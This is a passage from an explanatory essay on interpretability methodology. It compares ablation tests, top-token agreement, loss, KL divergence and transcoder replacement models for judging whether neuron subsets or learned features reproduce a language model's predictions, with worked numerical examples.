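To test whether the model needs the set, researchers can remove it and leave everything else running. In the invented XOR network, removing OR and AND together changes none of the four answers, so that pair is sufficient but not necessary. Removing neurons one at a time is not enough, as the three GPT-2 connections showed. To look for alternatives, researchers can repeat the search with the first set penalised or banned. Finding another circuit disproves uniqueness, but failing to find one is weaker evidence,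 because the search may have missed it.

Researchers can compare the computations by making the same change inside the subnetwork and the full network. On the input (0, 1), turning off OR changes the output of the OR and AND subnetwork to 0, while the full network still outputs 1 because RIGHT is on. This mismatch shows that the full network has a second source for its output, which comparing the outputs without the change would miss.

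The researchers tried this in the third post of the XOR series, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*. When they changed neurons shared by the full network and the subnetwork, keeping them within their normal range, subnetwork #34 followed the full network slightly better than #44. Extreme values did not help distinguish the subnetworks, probably because the neurons' outputs level off and most subnetworks end up in the same state. Changing neurons outside the subnetworks had little effect within the normal range, but extreme values made every subnetwork stop matching the full network. The researchers favour #34 overall, though they consider the gap too small to be conclusive.

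Changing a neuron's activation within its normal range is also the better test of what the neuron contributes. In another of Yavuz's experiments, zeroing 12 neurons in a small Qwen model cut its margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model relied on them even though they carried no detectable information about the particular city.

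Even a perfect result on internal interventions can leave more than one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches in one small network, including some for each algorithm.

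## Agreement on open text, one token at a time

A small XOR network can be tested on every binary input, and the name-prediction task has only two candidate answers. Ordinary text has too many possible inputs to test them all, and many more candidate answers. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands. Arora and colleagues found that a few hundred neurons can be enough to choose between "is" and "are", but a claim that some neurons account for a model's behaviour in general has to hold for whatever token comes next.

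### The model's top token and the token in the text

To measure agreement on open text, a researcher checks at each position in a passage whether the reduced predictor and the full model have the same most likely next token. The token that comes next in the passage takes the place of a correct label, but it is a poor substitute because most sentences could continue in several ways.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of" and the writer's next word is "tea". The full model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.50, "tea" 0.45 and "water" 0.05, so its top token differs from the writer's word, though neither continuation is a mistake. A reduced predictor with "coffee" as its top token agrees with the model, while one with "tea" disagrees with the model even though it matches the text.

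On the name task, GPT-2 small was right 99% of the time, so any accurate circuit had to agree with it on nearly every prompt. But on open text, if the full model and the reduced predictor each match the text half the time, they could agree on anywhere from 0% to 100% of tokens.

Researchers more often report loss, the average of −log P(token in the text). Loss also compares a predictor with the text, not the full model. For example, at two positions with two possible tokens each, the full model might give the tokens in the text probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while the reduced predictor gives them 0.3 and 0.6. Their average loss is the same, but their top tokens differ at both positions, so the agreement rate is zero.

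### Keeping only the strongest activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested how much of the neuron activity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a large mixture-of-experts model, is necessary on open text. Each MLP layer in this model contains many separate groups of neurons ("experts"), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One shared expert runs on every token.

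*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes the filter, which works on one token and one layer at a time. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. The filter keeps the 320 strongest activations (7.8%) and sets the rest to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. Applying it raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

This retained set changes with every token. A neuron that the filter drops after "a cup of" may be among the strongest after "the capital of France is". The result shows that on any one token, the model can lose most of its expert activations with little average damage to its predictions. It doesn't show that a fixed 7.8% of the neurons would be enough for every token, and over a long text the filter may keep most of them at least once.

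The 7.8% also leaves out the shared expert. When inneratom-ai included it, the filter kept about 18% of the active neurons, which implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

Tigges and colleagues' main figures measure several different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
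|---|---|
| 92.2% | Share of expert activations set to zero |
| 2.9% | Rise in loss |
| 95% | Accuracy of a judge model that predicts from a neuron's written description whether the neuron will fire in a passage, compared with random text |
| 73% | Share of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron that activations simulated from its description undo |

None of the four is an agreement rate or a benchmark score. A 2.9% rise in loss doesn't determine how often the filtered model's top token matches the full model's.

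The distinction matters because Goodfire's researchers use the filter to support a broader case for studying neurons directly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in another Qwen model have one main job. (A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation.) The estimate depends partly on how many weak activations a researcher counts. If the model behaves almost identically without its weak activations, a description of the strong ones covers most of what matters to its behavior. A small rise in loss is some evidence that the behavior is almost identical, but a direct comparison with the full model's outputs would be better.

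The result also varies between models. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families showed the same pattern. These sets are far larger than the verb-number circuits, though the filter selects neurons by how active they are, not by their effect on a particular choice.

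### How a small rise in loss can damage reasoning

Loss is an average over tokens, and some tokens matter more than others. Suppose the full model's loss is 2.0. A 2.9% rise then adds 0.058 per token. If the rise were spread evenly, the probability of each token in the text would fall by about 6%. If it all fell on one token in 50, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 2.9, which divides the token's probability by about 18. The probability of getting a step in a calculation right could then fall from 0.90 to 0.05.

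Tigges and colleagues treat reasoning separately from loss, and describe restoring it with "double-negative activations". The structure of the model's neurons suggests why a strength filter would remove these. Each neuron multiplies two numbers, usually called the gate and the up value, after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

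SiLU returns a large positive gate value nearly unchanged and turns a negative one into a small negative number, never below about −0.28. If the up value is also negative, the activation is positive but usually weak. For example, a gate of −1.3 and an up value of −2 give an activation of 0.56, while a gate of 3 and an up value of 2 give 5.7. A filter that keeps the strongest activations would tend to discard the 0.56, even if many such contributions together affect the answer.

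Activations that a researcher adds back also count as retained. The 7.8% figure corresponds to the 2.9% rise in loss, not to a claim about restored reasoning. A reasoning benchmark would also measure accuracy rather than agreement.

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) provides independent evidence that two ablations can raise loss equally but damage different abilities. The researchers zeroed only the negative values entering the nonlinear function of a small set of neurons with unusual activation patterns. This substantially raised perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and sharply lowered scores on two grammar benchmarks. They then did the same to many more of the other neurons, matching the effect on perplexity. This left grammar scores largely intact but lowered scores on other benchmarks more than the first ablation had.

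The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, asks which documents the results come from and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. Agreement works well for some of these tests. If the next token in a string of gibberish is random, the loss on it reveals little about either predictor, but a researcher can still check whether the filtered model and the full model have the same top token.

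### Replacing neurons with learned features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaces a model's MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder and measures whether the top token stays the same. The transcoder's units, called features, are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

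Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's outputs and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token. This objective doesn't directly reward predicting the right next token, so the agreement rate tests the transcoder on something it wasn't trained to optimise.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction and let attention run as usual. For an 18-layer language model, the resulting "replacement model" with their largest transcoder had the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts.

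That figure applies to a narrow selection of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled varied text at random, then kept only the cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. They wanted to exclude "boring" tokens, such as the last word of "the United States of America". Leaving these out probably lowers the agreement rate, since a confident prediction is harder to change.

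The original model is right on every selected prompt, so the 50% is both the correct agreement described in earlier sections and the replacement model's accuracy on those prompts. This figure doesn't measure how often the replacement model reproduces the original model's predictions when they differ from the text, as they often do in ordinary writing.

Measuring agreement only on tokens the original model predicts correctly can leave overall agreement uncertain. Suppose the original predicts 40% of tokens correctly with high confidence, and the replacement model matches 95% of those predictions. The original predicts another 25% correctly with less confidence, and the replacement matches half. On the remaining 35%, the original's top token differs from the text, and nobody has measured agreement. Overall agreement could then be anywhere from 50.5% to 85.5%.

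Still, 50% agreement is much more impressive here than on a task with two possible answers, because a predictor that always gave the same common token would match only a small share of the original model's top tokens. An unrelated language model of similar ability would be a harder baseline to beat.

Ameisen and colleagues also applied the test to the original neurons, zeroing those with activations below a threshold. Goodfire's filter is similar, but it was scored by loss instead of by matching top tokens. Running the same comparison on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would directly measure how closely the filtered model matches the full one. Until then, Goodfire's 2.9% and Anthropic's 50% can't be used to rank neurons against features, because the models, texts and measures all differ.

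The replacement model falls short partly because errors build up from layer to layer. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its inputs already contain the errors of earlier layers. As a rough illustration, if each of 17 replaced layers independently had a 4% chance of permanently changing the top token, the top token would stay the same about half the time.

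### Why adding the error back proves little

To study a single prompt in detail, Ameisen and colleagues use a different version, the local replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version preserves the original MLP outputs by adding the error back to each reconstruction. If an MLP outputs 9 and the features reconstruct 6, the researcher adds back the error of 3. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Every activation and output score then matches the original model's exactly on that prompt.

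The match would be just as exact with useless features. Suppose part of a model squares its input, and a researcher studies it at x = 3, where the output is 9. The table gives three possible reconstructions, each with the error that must be added to get 9 at that point.

| Computation | Error added | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: x² | none | 9 | 16 |
| Features compute 6x | −9 | 9 | 15 |
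| Features compute 2x | +3 | 9 | 11 |
| Features always give 0 | +9 | 9 | 9 |

All three reconstructions match the original exactly at x = 3, including one that ignores its input, because the error is defined by subtraction to make up any difference. If the input changes to x = 4 and the recorded error stays fixed, the reconstructions differ in how well they match the original, because any change in their output now has to come from the features.

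Ameisen and colleagues make the same argument by comparing the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The local model's perfect match on the unperturbed prompt is therefore not evidence about the features, so they test the features by perturbing them and checking whether the original model's later activations and outputs change as the local model predicts. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

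Much of the agreement can also come from the error. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs of a computation, each error is a separate node with no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't explain where it came from. A report of 100% agreement with the errors included should therefore also give the rate without them.

### From one token to a hundred

A reduced predictor can agree with the full model on most tokens but rarely match it over a long passage. If it agrees on 98% of tokens and its disagreements are independent, the probability that 100 tokens all match is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

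| Agreement per token | Probability that 100 tokens all match, if independent |
|---|---|
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Real disagreements aren't independent, because they are more likely where the full model's margin is small, and some passages have many more close choices than others. Suppose 80% of passages have a disagreement rate of 0.5% per token, and the other 20% have a rate of 8%. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a random 100-token passage has no disagreements is 0.8 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 48%.

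The average rate alone doesn't determine how many passages match completely. No passage would match completely if each contained exactly two disagreements, but 98% would if all the disagreements fell in the other 2%. A researcher making a claim about whole passages should count matching passages directly.

The result also depends on where the text comes from. In one kind of test, the full model generates a passage by always choosing its top token, and the reduced predictor then predicts each token from the full model's preceding text. A wrong prediction at token 20 counts as a disagreement, but the reduced predictor still receives the full model's first 20 tokens when it predicts token 21. Agreement and accuracy are the same on such a passage because each token in it is the full model's top token.

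In the other kind of test, the reduced predictor writes freely from the same prompt. Its choice at token 20 becomes part of the text, so the two passages can diverge from there. Suppose the full model writes "The bridge is safe to cross" and the reduced predictor writes "The bridge is not safe to cross". The extra word reverses the meaning and shifts every later word by one place, so comparing the passages position by position would give no matches after "is". By contrast, writing "a car" instead of "the car" might have no lasting effect.

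If the reduced predictor and the full model always choose their top token, testing the reduced predictor on the full model's text and letting it write by itself give the same result up to the first mismatch. A reduced predictor that matches all 100 tokens of the full model's text will also write those 100 tokens by itself. If it had a 98% chance of matching each token, independently of the others, it would match 49 tokens on average before the first mismatch. After that, the agreement rate on the full model's text no longer measures what the reduced predictor would write by itself, and comparing the two passages' final answers or meaning is more informative than comparing their tokens by position.

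### When KL divergence and agreement rank predictors differently

KL divergence compares whole sets of probabilities, so it can rank two reduced predictors in the opposite order from the agreement rate. Take the cup of coffee again:

| | Coffee | Tea | Water | Top token matches | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Predictor A | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 | No | 0.003 |
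| Predictor B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.695 |

For Predictor B, the divergence is 0.50 × log(0.50/0.90) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.05), with natural logarithms. "Water" adds nothing because its probability is unchanged. Most of the total comes from "tea", which Predictor B makes nine times less likely.

Which predictor is the better copy depends on how the model will be used. If the model always writes its top token, only Predictor B reproduces this step. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, Predictor A is much closer, because the full model would write "tea" about 450 times in 1,000, Predictor A about 490 times and Predictor B only 50.

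KL divergence has weaknesses too. It has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the reduced predictor gives almost no probability can dominate the average. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. For Predictor B, weighting by the full model's probabilities gives 0.695, while weighting by the predictor's own gives 0.42. A low divergence also doesn't guarantee that the top tokens match, as Predictor A shows.

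Removing a neuron that contributes to an answer may leave the top token unchanged, as with the addition neurons in Llama. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

When text is sampled from the full model's own probabilities, the expected rise in loss from replacing the full model with the reduced predictor exactly equals the KL divergence. In the example, the expected loss on tokens sampled this way is 0.856 for the full model and 1.551 for Predictor B, so the KL divergence is 0.695.

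The relation does not hold on text that the full model did not generate. If people always wrote "coffee" at this point, Predictor B's loss would be 0.105 and the full model's 0.693. Predictor B would look better than the full model, even though it badly distorts the model's probabilities.
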